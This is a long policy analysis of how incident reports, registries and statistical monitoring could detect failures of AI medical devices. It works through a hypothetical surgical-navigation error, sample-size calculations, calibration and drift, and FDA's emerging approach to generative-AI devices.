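Hospitals can already collect much of this automatically. The American College of Radiology (ACR) runs Assess-AI, a registry that tracks how AI products perform in practice. The registry gathers AI results, details of each scan, patient demographics and the text of radiologists' reports from the hospital's own systems, according to ACR's *What Data is Used*. The scan details include the scanner's manufacturer, according to ACR's *About Assess-AI*. An incident report could include the same information for a single case.

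The clinician's report and the log would sometimes conflict. For example, the log may record that a warning appeared on the screen, while the surgeon ticks "not shown". Either could be wrong, because the surgeon may have been looking at the patient or another window may have covered the warning. An investigator with only one of the two accounts would not know there was a discrepancy to look into.

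### Near misses and unknown involvement

Sebin and Karaman Sebin report that only 4% of the 266 reports in the smallest MAUDE analysis described near misses. Near-miss reports are valuable for attribution because the person who caught the error saw the wrong output and knows what they did instead. They also arrive before anyone is hurt. As with other reports, a high count may only mean that staff are careful.

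People will miss some errors unless software looks for them. *Nurse-Led Large Language Model Chatbot for Predicting and Preventing Complications*, the plan for a trial with heart bypass patients, defines one kind of AI error in advance as the system giving no high-risk alert in the 48 hours before a serious complication or unplanned readmission. A computer can find such cases even if no one suspects the AI. A safety board will then judge whether they reflect the model's limits, poor data or the way people used the system. A hospital could use a similar rule to open draft reports, though many would concern complications that no model could have predicted.

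The form also needs an "unknown" option for whether AI was involved, because ECRI's survey showed that even safety leaders often cannot tell. Duke Health manages more than 100 algorithms, according to Healthcare Innovation, and a nurse cannot know which of them affected a particular patient. If the form offered only yes and no, people who were unsure would have to guess, and analysts would count many of their guesses as evidence that AI was absent.

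When a clinician answers "unknown", the hospital should look for the answer. *AI Safety in Health Systems* (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026) recommends that each hospital keep a searchable list of all its clinical AI tools. A reviewer could compare the list with the patient's record and add "yes" or "no" beside the clinician's answer. The original answer is worth keeping because, if a tool has many "unknown" reports, staff probably do not realise they are using it.

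### One navigation error, reported twice

In a hypothetical case, a surgeon uses a navigation system while operating on a woman's sinuses. An AI function has outlined the thin bone between her sinuses and her eye on a scan taken before the operation, and the screen shows how far the instrument is from that outline. The screen shows 3 mm of clearance when the instrument breaks through the bone. Afterward, the woman has double vision and needs another operation.

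In a report today, the surgeon writes that the navigation display was inaccurate and that the instrument entered the eye socket. The manufacturer ticks "serious injury" and enters a code for an incorrect result. It adds that the hospital did not return the device, that it could not confirm a malfunction, and that surgeons should check the display against the patient's anatomy. The manufacturer concludes "Cause Not Established", and the report does not mention AI.

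The same event in the new format would look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| AI function involved | Yes: outlining the bone around the eye |
| AI state | On |
| Model version and last update | Version 4.1, default settings, installed 9 days earlier |
| Input reference and quality | Scan stored, passed all checks; instrument tracking passed its last check 40 minutes before the injury |
| Output and stated confidence | Outline stored; 94% |
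| What the user saw and did | Outline shown without a warning; accepted |
| Operator's experience | 200 or more sinus operations; 50–199 with this system |
| Site and patient group | Hospital 17, scanner model C, woman aged 50–59, earlier sinus surgery |
| How the error was found | Noticed at the time |
| Replay | Version 4.1: same output, 3.5 mm too close to the eye. Version 4.0: different output, within 0.5 mm of the bone |

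For the replay, a radiologist marked the true position of the bone on the stored scan without seeing either outline. The result can be compared with the clearance on the screen:

true clearance = displayed clearance − error in the outline = 3.0 − 3.5 = −0.5 mm

If the tracking was accurate, the instrument was already half a millimetre past the bone when the surgeon seemed to have 3 mm to spare. In that case, the AI's error was large enough to explain the injury on its own.

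| Explanation | After the present-day report | After the new report |
|---|---|---|
| The AI was off | Possible | Ruled out |
| The AI put the outline in the wrong place | Possible | Strongly supported |
| The scan was poor | Possible | Unlikely |
| The tracking put the instrument in the wrong place | Possible | Less likely, but the patient's head may have moved after the last check |
| The surgeon overrode a correct display | Possible | Ruled out |
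| The surgeon lacked practice | Possible | Less likely |
| The injury would have happened without the AI | Possible | Possible |

The new report can't rule out the last explanation because it supports only one of the two comparisons needed for attribution. A correct outline would have warned the surgeon, but no form can establish from a single case what would have happened without any outline. The surgeon might have gone more slowly, or might have broken through the bone anyway because the earlier operation had removed the usual landmarks.

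### How a regulator would group the reports

A single report of a misplaced outline does not show who else is at risk. Suppose 20 hospitals performed 12,000 operations with the system, 6,000 with each of its two versions, and surgeons reported 25 misplaced outlines. The system counts the operations it is used in, so the manufacturer can supply the denominators for calculating reporting rates.

| | Version 4.0 | Version 4.1 |
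|---|---|---|
| No earlier sinus surgery | 5 reports in 5,100 operations (1.0 per 1,000) | 5 reports in 5,100 operations (1.0 per 1,000) |
| Earlier sinus surgery | 1 report in 900 operations (1.1 per 1,000) | 14 reports in 900 operations (15.6 per 1,000) |
| All patients | 6 reports in 6,000 operations (1.0 per 1,000) | 19 reports in 6,000 operations (3.2 per 1,000) |

Grouping by version alone shows that reports tripled after the update. Adding the patient group shows that the whole increase came from people who had previously had sinus surgery. At the rate for other patients, 900 operations would have produced about one report instead of 14. The regulator could tell hospitals to return to version 4.0 only for patients with previous sinus surgery.

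The site field would help the regulator check another explanation, that the problem is local to one hospital. If the 14 reports came from 11 hospitals with several makes of scanner, the update would be the likely cause. If 12 came from one hospital, the regulator would look first at that hospital's scanner, settings and surgeons. The experience field would help the regulator assess whether the surgeons' inexperience played a part, if it also had counts of how often novices and experts used each version.

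Closer checking could also explain the pattern. Perhaps the manufacturer sent a notice about patients with earlier surgery when it released version 4.1, and surgeons began checking those outlines more closely. If most of the 14 reports listed "publicity" as how the error was found, the true error rate might not have changed. If most of the surgeons noticed the error during an operation and nobody had sent a notice, this explanation would be much weaker.

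A regulator who compares enough groups will find some differences by chance. Two versions, 20 hospitals and five patient groups make 200 combinations, so a test with a 1-in-100 false alarm rate would give about two false alarms. The pattern is therefore only a reason to investigate, and the quickest check would be to run a few hundred stored scans from patients with earlier surgery through both versions and compare the outlines.

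Without the counts of operations, the regulator could still compare shares of reports. Patients with earlier surgery account for 74% of the reports on version 4.1 (14 of 19) and 17% of those on version 4.0 (1 of 6). This difference is enough to prompt the same check, although the 17% figure depends on a single report.

### Proposals for changing what reports contain

Babic and colleagues propose adding a second kind of report to those on individual events. Each quarter, a manufacturer would report to FDA only if it had significantly updated the training data or if the device's conditions of use had substantially changed. They accept that "substantially" is vague and expect manufacturers to report doubtful cases. Before the first injury in the navigation example, FDA might have learned from such a report that version 4.1 had new training data. The manufacturer could add the number of uses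 to the same report. Babic and colleagues also want someone independent to investigate serious injuries and deaths before manufacturers file the reports, though that would delay the early warnings the reports are meant to provide.

The American Hospital Association's *AHA Letter to FDA on AI enabled Medical Devices* (2025) asks FDA to add two AI-specific variables to device reports. One is algorithmic stability, which Babic and colleagues define as giving similar outputs for similar patients. The other is any difference between the training data and the patients a hospital treats. Both matter, but a nurse reporting a single event cannot observe either. Assessing stability requires at least two patients, and only the manufacturer may know what was in the training data. These variables would fit better in the manufacturer's part of the report or in the quarterly updates. The letter also describes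 the present categories as simply malfunction, injury or death, which overlooks the two AI codes that manufacturers can enter after an investigation.

Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people, has begun to reward hospitals' and clinics' own reporting systems. Its 2026 payment rule added an activity on patient safety and AI to the system that adjusts clinicians' payments according to their performance (ADvancing States, *2026 Physician Fee Schedule Final Rule*). To earn credit, a practice must add a field for "AI-attributable events", including near misses (MDinteractive, *2026 MIPS IA_PSPA_34*). It must also have procedures for identifying causes and preventing repeats. The rule usefully covers any electronic tool that supports clinical decisions, not only medical devices. But the field would be better labelled "AI may have been involved", because a clinician who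 is unsure about the cause may leave a field for "attributable" events empty.

At Duke Health, a clinician with AI expertise and the people responsible for the tool join the review of each flagged event (Joyce et al.). Duke tracks events by tool, location and severity, and adjusts the counts to make them comparable. ECRI's channel accepts reports from any hospital, and ECRI investigates each one, tells the sender what it found, and warns manufacturers and regulators about hazards. A single hospital might see one misplaced outline in a year, so finding a fault in version 4.1 would depend on a national channel like this one.

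Proposals from outside medicine deal better with events that have several causes. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) offers a template with separate boxes for data problems, model problems, problems in the wider system, problems in the setting, user behaviour, organisational problems and gaps in policy. It also distinguishes the main contributing system from any others. A reporter could therefore record both a misplaced outline and an overloaded surgical team.

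### The dispute between hospitals and manufacturers

The hospital association wrote its letter in response to FDA's request for comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. Manufacturers also responded. Most of those quoted in *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*, published by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, opposed a separate system for AI. AdvaMed, a trade association, said the answer was "not to build new postmarket frameworks uniquely for AI" but to use the quality rules that already apply to every device company.

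The industry's stronger argument is that a separate reporting system for AI would make companies investigate the same event twice under different rules. Another trade association, the Medical Device Manufacturers Association, pointed out that companies must already monitor feedback, handle complaints, control faulty products and make improvements. Olympus, which makes endoscopes, said manufacturers already collect device logs and complaints. On this view, a company that learns of a misplaced outline must investigate it whether or not FDA's form has a box for the model version. The Health Innovation Alliance, whose members include health care providers and patient advocates, added that oversight should depend on risk, with mandatory studies for high-risk devices and lighter rules for administrative software.

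This argument is weak because a quality system keeps most of the information inside the company. FDA can inspect the files, but it cannot group reports by version if the version never reaches its database. The controls also do not always work. RAPS notes that complaint handling is among the most common problems FDA inspectors have recorded under the new quality rules, though that finding covers device companies in general. And if manufacturers already collect the logs, as Olympus said, copying a version number from a log into a report should take little effort.

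Hospitals have their own interests. The American Hospital Association wants vendors to be responsible for monitoring, because hospitals often cannot see how a model works and small rural ones lack the staff. It also asks FDA to exempt software that supports clinicians' decisions but is not legally a medical device. The exemption would reduce hospitals' work, but such software can also mislead clinicians, and Medicare's new activity deliberately includes it.

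FDA and manufacturers disagree less about report content than the headlines suggest. FDA asked about monitoring performance, and the industry comments quoted by RAPS do not mention report form fields. FDA could add the version and AI state to its existing form without creating the separate framework that manufacturers oppose.

### Burden, secrecy and legal risk

Longer forms can reduce reporting. ECRI blames under-reporting partly on overly complex systems, according to TechTarget. Longpre and colleagues compared forms with 7 to 53 fields and found that people who file reports want short forms, while those who receive them want detail. If a hospital files 300 reports a year, a two-minute form takes its staff 10 hours, and a 15-minute form takes 75. Longpre and colleagues designed a form that has up to 30 fields but requires only six, and it shows some questions only when earlier answers make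 them relevant. Automatic logging would reduce the work further, but it costs money, and many hospitals lack the resources to monitor AI, MedTech Dive reports. The manufacturer would therefore have to build the logging into the product.

Privacy is a concern because a few ordinary facts can identify a patient. For example, only one woman in her fifties may have had a second sinus operation at a certain hospital in a given week. According to ACR, Assess-AI replaces patient and physician identifiers before a hospital submits its data, and only that hospital can look up who they were. A report could likewise link to a scan that stays at the hospital. FDA would see the site and age band, but the public version could omit them when a group is very small. Outside researchers would then be less able to find faults that affect one site, which is reasonable if FDA looks for those faults itself.

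Manufacturers may regard alert thresholds, training data and the model itself as trade secrets. Version numbers and update dates reveal little to a competitor, so FDA could publish those and keep the settings confidential. For replays, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* suggests giving investigators access at the developer's premises or through a restricted connection for sufficiently serious incidents. *Considerations for Policymakers* (2026), from the California health foundation CHCF, also recommends transparency rules that protect competitively sensitive information. This compromise fails if the company alone decides what is sensitive, as the redacted crash reports on Tesla's automation illustrate.

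Concerns about legal exposure are harder to answer. If a surgeon ticks "under 10" for experience and "accepted" for the AI's output, a patient's lawyer could use both answers. Hospitals have reason to worry too, because contracts usually protect makers of electronic health records from liability, and Ratwani sees the same pattern developing with AI. Hospitals that work with a patient safety organisation, which collects and analyses safety reports from many hospitals, may qualify for federal confidentiality protections, according to American Data Network's *Hospital Event Reporting*. These protections depend on how the hospital organises the work, and they generally do not cover reports that other laws require. Joyce and colleagues suggest legal protections for hospitals that share information about AI safety.

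Such protections could also hide evidence from injured patients. In the TruDi case, a patient tried and failed to question the manufacturer before suing. A fair rule might protect what surgeons write in the report so that they answer honestly, but leave the device log available to the patient. The log would exist whether or not anyone filed a report, so protecting it would do little to encourage reporting.

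### Do people fill in added fields?

The last objection is that people will leave the new fields empty, and the evidence so far supports it. Every report in Babic and colleagues' sample lacked the event's location, and carmakers left injury severity out of most of their early Level 2 crash reports despite the threat of large fines.

The user's response to the AI may be the hardest field to fill. *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care*, a systematic review, found that none of its 11 studies reported whether clinicians had agreed with the AI or overridden it. If researchers studying an AI tool don't report this, busy hospital staff are unlikely to report it without a log to consult.

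Even if the form requires an answer, people can enter "unknown" every time. The form could ask why the answer is unknown: nobody checked, the record does not exist, or the company that holds it would not share it. The first reason calls for a follow-up with whoever might know, by phone, the second for a change to the product, and the third for a demand from the regulator. FDA could also publish how often each manufacturer gives each reason.

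Empty fields are less misleading if they are spread evenly across versions. If 40% of the reports in the navigation example lacked a version, about eight of the 14 reports on version 4.1 would still include it, compared with one or none on version 4.0. But if hospitals recorded the version only after hearing about a faulty update, the new version would look worse than it was.

Automatic collection should prevent many blank fields, but few hospitals have tried it on a large scale. Four health systems were fully live in Assess-AI and dozens more were preparing to join when Radiology Business published *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI*. Medicare requires proof that the AI field exists but not that anyone uses it, and Duke, MedStar and ECRI do not seem to have published how often staff complete their new AI fields.

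A fairly cheap trial could supply the missing evidence. Researchers could randomly assign 40 hospitals to use either a bare AI flag or the six questions with an automatic log, then compare how many reports each group files and how many of those identify the AI version. They could also check a sample of clinicians' answers against the logs to see whether they are accurate.

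## Failures visible only across many patients

Even if a hospital fully completed a better form after every injury, it might never report a model whose outputs each look reasonable. Suppose software gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease, and the patient turns out to be healthy. The software may still have been right, because one in five patients with that score should be healthy. In an example from Babic and colleagues, however, the software gives the same 80% to each of 100 patients, and only 30 of them have the disease. Together, the 100 results show that the software's estimates are wrong, even though no single result could prove it.

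A model is *calibrated* if its probabilities match what happens, so that about 80% of the patients it scores at 80% have the disease. Among 100 such patients, about 80 should have it, give or take four, and chance cannot explain a total of 30. An error this large would be obvious early, since a calibrated model would produce three or fewer cases among the first ten patients only about once in 1,200 times. Smaller errors take longer to find. If 75% of the patients scored at 80% had the disease, a hospital would need about 530 of them to have an 80% chance of noticing the error.

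Some of the 70 healthy patients might have had an unnecessary biopsy. Each of their doctors would have seen an ordinary false alarm and had no malfunction to report.

Calibration is not enough to make a model useful. Software that gave each of 100 patients a 30% chance of having a disease would be perfectly calibrated if 30 of them had it, but it could not tell the sick from the healthy. A correct output can also mislead people. Babic and colleagues describe a hypothetical diabetes model that displays risk as log odds, a statistical scale that most people find hard to convert to percentages. A log odds of 0.85 means a 70% chance, but a hurried doctor could read it as 85%. Comparing the model's outputs with later diagnoses would not reveal this problem.

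### When patients or diseases change

A calibrated model can become inaccurate through drift, which takes two main forms. In *covariate shift*, the mix of inputs changes. For example, a model trained on obese younger men might start receiving data from older men who are not obese. In *concept drift*, the relationship between the inputs and the outcome changes, so the same readings tend to precede different outcomes than before.

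A hospital's mix of patients and the meaning of a symptom can change at the same time. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson et al., 2021) describes how the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a widely used model for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in April 2020. The model was producing too many spurious alerts because the pandemic had changed who was in the hospital and made fever a less reliable sign of bacterial sepsis.

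Wong and colleagues (2021) counted the same product's alerts at 24 US hospitals in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*. Daily alerts rose 43% in the weeks after the first COVID-19 cases, although the number of patients fell 35%, so alerts per patient more than doubled. Many of the new patients were severely ill, so the increase does not prove that the model had become less accurate. A nurse who saw one false alert would have had little reason to think anything had changed.

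Counting alerts takes little effort and requires no outcome data, but it misses some concept drift. If a new treatment halved the death rate from a disease, a model that predicts deaths could receive the same inputs and produce the same number of alerts, even though its predicted risks would now be twice as high as they should be.

### When an average hides a group

Accuracy can also differ between groups of patients without any change over time. Suppose triage software examines 1,000 scans that show a bleed:

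| Patients | Bleeds | Caught | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 80 | 900 | 828 | 92% |
| 80 and over | 100 | 72 | 72% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

The software performs exactly as labelled if its label states 90%, yet it misses bleeds in the oldest patients three and a half times as often as in younger ones. A hospital that sees two such patients a month would take years to notice the difference.

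*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) describes software that a large US hospital used to choose patients for extra help with complex illnesses. The software ranked patients by the predicted cost of their care. The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so among patients whose scores qualified them automatically, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. The researchers estimated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

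The software predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so checking its predictions against later bills would not have revealed the problem. The researchers found it by linking the scores to medical records. A patient whom the software passed over would not have known that they could have received help if their bills had been higher, and so had nothing to report.

### How many uses it takes to see a rise in harm

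Suppose a product harms one patient in 1,000, and an update doubles that to two. To compare the old and new versions, researchers need a sample large enough to distinguish the increase from chance. The usual standard allows a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed and requires an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For harm rates p₁ and p₂, the approximate number of uses in each group is:

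uses per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

= 7.84 × (0.000999 + 0.001996) ÷ 0.001² ≈ 23,500

The 1.96 comes from the 5% standard and the 0.84 from the 80% standard. A more cautious version of the calculation gives about 25,500, in line with the rough figure of 25,000 operations per group for surgical AI. The number rises steeply for smaller increases and falls steeply for more common events:

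| Change to detect | Uses needed in each group |
|---|---|
| Harm rises from 0.1% to 0.2% | 23,500 |
| Harm rises from 0.1% to 0.15% | 78,000 |
| Harm rises from 0.1% to 0.12% | 430,000 |
| Wrong outputs rise from 5% to 10% | 430 |

A hospital that performs 10,000 head scans a year would need well over two years with each version to detect the doubling, and the manufacturer might replace the model before then. A hundred such hospitals could collect enough scans in nine days, though they would still have to wait to learn what happened to the patients. If the update harmed only a group that makes up a tenth of patients, the hospitals would need ten times as many scans.

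Passive reports would be almost useless for this comparison. The 23,500 uses would produce about 24 harms with the old version and 47 with the new one. If people reported 2% of those harms, the regulator could expect about half a report on the old version and one on the new.

Researchers therefore need a log of every use, including the vast majority in which nothing went wrong, to calculate rates of harm. The log must record the model version and enough about the patient to compare groups. Researchers must also link each use to the patient's outcome, which may appear months later in another hospital's records. Otherwise they can count only the harms that somebody connected with the software.

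A hospital can detect a change in wrong outputs with far fewer uses than a change in injuries, because wrong outputs are much more common (last row of the table). It would still need outcome data to learn whether the additional errors hurt anyone, because clinicians may catch most of them.

### Where the data could come from

A *device registry* collects information on every patient treated with a type of device at participating hospitals, whether or not anything goes wrong. The radiology registry Assess-AI does something similar for imaging software. Comparing the AI's results with radiologists' reports can reveal that agreement is falling at one hospital or with one make of scanner. But a radiologist who has seen the AI's answer may agree with it because of automation bias, so high agreement does not prove the answer was right.

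Electronic health records can supply the outcomes. In a study of hip replacements, Callahan and colleagues used software to identify each patient's implant from the surgeon's report. With doctors' notes, they found differences between implants in the risk of repeat surgery that the coded data alone did not show. Patients who later needed repeat surgery had an average of 4.97 earlier mentions of hip pain, compared with 3.23 for those who did not. Some of that gap may exist because patients with problems see their doctors more often. Still, counting mentions of pain across thousands of patients could provide an early warning, even though nobody would report that pain to FDA.

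The same approach would be harder with AI. A surgeon normally records which implant went into a patient's hip, but a doctor seldom records which version of a model analyzed a scan. The hospital would have to add the version from the device's log.

FDA's Sentinel system, used mainly to study drugs and vaccines, could cover far more people. FDA sends a program to insurers and health systems, which run it on their own records and return summary results, so patients' full records stay where they are. Much of the data comes from insurance claims, which reliably show that a patient had a head scan and later went to hospital. Claims usually don't show whether AI examined the scan, although a few AI services have their own billing codes. Until the records include that information, Sentinel cannot reliably separate patients exposed to a given model from everyone else.

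Hospitals can also routinely compare a model's outputs with later diagnoses, but the comparison can mislead if the output determines who gets tested. Suppose software examines 10,000 chest X-rays, of which 100 show a cancer. It flags 500 patients for a more detailed scan, including 70 of those with cancer. The other 30 patients with cancer go home without the scan. A month later, the hospital knows only of the 70 cancers the software flagged, so the software appears to have caught 100% of cancers when it actually caught 70%.

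The hospital could wait two years for the missed cancers to appear, or ask radiologists to re-examine a random sample of the 9,500 X-rays that the software passed as normal. But a sample of 500 would contain only one or two of the missed cancers, so a useful estimate would need thousands of X-rays.

Few AI products have a strong record of patient outcomes to monitor against. Lunde (2026) searched for trials and publications on the 1,357 AI devices that FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. Only 34 (2.5%) were linked to a registered prospective trial, 12 had posted results, and three had been studied for outcomes such as deaths, illness or readmissions. The search covered one trial registry and one publication database, so it could have missed studies that did not name the product. Even if it missed nine out of ten outcome studies, only about 2% of the devices would have one.

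### When treatment makes a good model look bad

Monitoring has a deeper problem when a prediction prompts treatment that prevents the predicted outcome. Suppose a model gives each of 1,000 patients a 40% chance of deteriorating, and 400 would indeed deteriorate under ordinary care. The alerts lead staff to treat all 1,000 early, which prevents half of the cases. Only 200 patients deteriorate, so the model appears to have overstated the risk by a factor of two.

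If the manufacturer retrained the model on these records, the new version would fit them more accurately by predicting a 20% risk for such patients. With an alert threshold of 30%, it would stop flagging them. Staff would then stop treating them early, and the number who deteriorate would return to 400 in every 1,000.

Conversely, if staff ignored every alert, 400 patients would deteriorate, and the model would look perfectly calibrated despite helping nobody. A prediction can also cause the outcome it predicts. If a model gives a patient almost no chance of survival and doctors therefore withdraw intensive treatment, the patient's death will count as a correct prediction.

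Recording what staff did after each output helps, but patients who receive treatment usually differ from those who do not. *Shadow deployment* is a cleaner test. The model runs on real patients while the hospital hides its outputs from staff, which shows how often the predicted events happen without the model's influence. This works best before adoption, because hiding alerts from staff who depend on them could be dangerous. In a staggered rollout, hospitals that have not yet received the model can provide a later comparison.

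### What FDA is asking about generative AI

On 18 August 2026 FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper on devices whose AI produces text or other open-ended output. Such a device can answer the same question differently on different days, and no test before sale can cover everything users might ask. FDA therefore asks whether it should accept more uncertainty about benefits and risks before sale in exchange for stronger monitoring afterwards.

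Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists three possible parts of that monitoring. Manufacturers would periodically repeat the tests the device passed before sale, clinicians would review samples of real inputs and outputs, and manufacturers would watch for drift. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) reports that FDA also asks whether other AI systems could do some of the checking, while recognising that somebody would have to evaluate those systems too.

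These checks would find many faults sooner than counting injuries would. But a manufacturer could do all three without learning what happened to any patient. Sampling can also miss rare errors. If one output in 1,000 is dangerous, a clinician who reads 500 has a 39% chance of seeing at least one.

A device's manufacturer may not control when the model changes, because many products will rely on a general-purpose model that another company could update without the manufacturer's involvement. FDA asks how manufacturers should detect such updates. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes one way, which is to run a fixed set of test cases every night and look for changes in the answers. That could reveal a new model within a day, but not a change in the patients, because the test cases stay the same.

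Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get AI devices authorised, strongly supports accepting less evidence before sale in exchange for monitoring afterwards. It argues that a study before sale tests one version on one group of patients, months before launch, while monitoring continues as the product changes. The argument is sound for faults that appear only in use, but the policy would save Innolitics' clients money, and some patients would be harmed. In the earlier example, the new version would harm about 24 additional people during the 23,500 uses needed to detect the increase. Monitoring also protects patients only if someone has the power and the duty to act on the results.

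Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, doubts that FDA will make the trade readily. Earlier FDA guidance allowed data collected after sale to fill some gaps in the evidence, but in Lenz's experience the agency has been reluctant to rely on it. Lenz also thinks the monitoring proposals may require new legal powers, a question that FDA deliberately leaves open in its paper.

FDA received more than 500 comments with widely varying advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asks that monitoring requirements rise gradually with risk. Otherwise, a small difference in how FDA describes two products could lead to very different obligations, and companies might design around the boundary. The Chamber also wants FDA to consider the harm from sending people to hospital unnecessarily, not only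 the harm from failing to send them. Reports would miss unnecessary visits because each patient goes home relieved, and the advice can be seen to be too cautious only when the visits are counted together.

The disagreement over whether FDA needs new rules predates the paper. According to Al-Faruque (2025), in *Stakeholders disagree over FDA’s regulatory approach to generative AI*, AdvaMed argued after a November 2024 FDA advisory meeting that the agency's existing tools were sufficient for generative AI, while the American College of Radiology wanted FDA to update them. MedTech Dive reported that AdvaMed later told FDA that no single approach to monitoring suits all AI devices. The measurements do need to vary by device, since a sepsis alert and a scan reader fail in different ways, but this is a weaker objection to requiring every manufacturer to log the model version and count uses.

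FDA's policy on generative AI devices is at an early stage. Its discussion paper is not even draft guidance, and Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) expects that formal policy could take months or years. FDA published a similar paper on AI devices in 2019, and the main guidance followed years later. There may be few products to regulate so far. Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* says FDA does not appear to have authorised any device that uses generative AI. Innolitics describes UpDoc, which FDA cleared in December 2025, as having a narrow language-model function under a clinician's supervision. Innolitics also says that UpDoc's conversation surrounds a fixed medical protocol, so the two sources may simply differ on what counts as a device that uses generative AI.

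### ECRI's contract

On 18 November 2026 Marcus Schabacker, who runs ECRI, said the organisation had received an FDA contract to help develop a way of evaluating AI devices in hospitals over time. ECRI is looking for US hospitals to help build it, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA to track how AI* (2026). Schabacker did not give the contract's value, a timetable or the names of any hospitals, so it is too early to know whether the work will link AI use to patients' outcomes.

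Schabacker also said that ECRI had extended its network for reporting device problems to AI and had begun to receive reports. If someone reported that software misses bleeds in very old patients, ECRI could examine that group in the hospital data to see whether the report was an isolated case.

Schabacker was sceptical of relying on a clinician to review each output. A hospital can require someone to look at every X-ray and still not know how often a brief look catches a serious error. He urged hospitals to decide, before installing a product, who has the authority to turn it off. The Michigan hospital had a committee with that authority when its sepsis alert became unreliable.

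### What passive reports still catch

Monitoring can only measure what people have chosen to record. If a transfer fault kept a scan from reaching the triage model, the model's log would have no entry for that patient, and a comparison of the model's outputs with diagnoses would leave the patient out. A nurse who noticed the delay could still report it.

People can also report problems that nobody thought to measure. An accuracy check on the home heart monitor would have counted "normal" as correct for a person with a regular rhythm, even during a heart attack. A study of whether the WAVE platform's alerts were accurate could easily have missed that some alerts did not reach the right staff.

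Reports can also come from small hospitals that cannot afford to join a registry and from patients using a device at home. A single bizarre error would barely change a monitoring programme's statistics, but a clear report from someone who recognised it could give the manufacturer enough detail to reproduce it.

Members of FDA's advisory committee seem to have thought both approaches were needed. According to RAPS, their suggestions for generative AI included a central database for error reports and periodic reviews of chat transcripts, which do not depend on anyone complaining.
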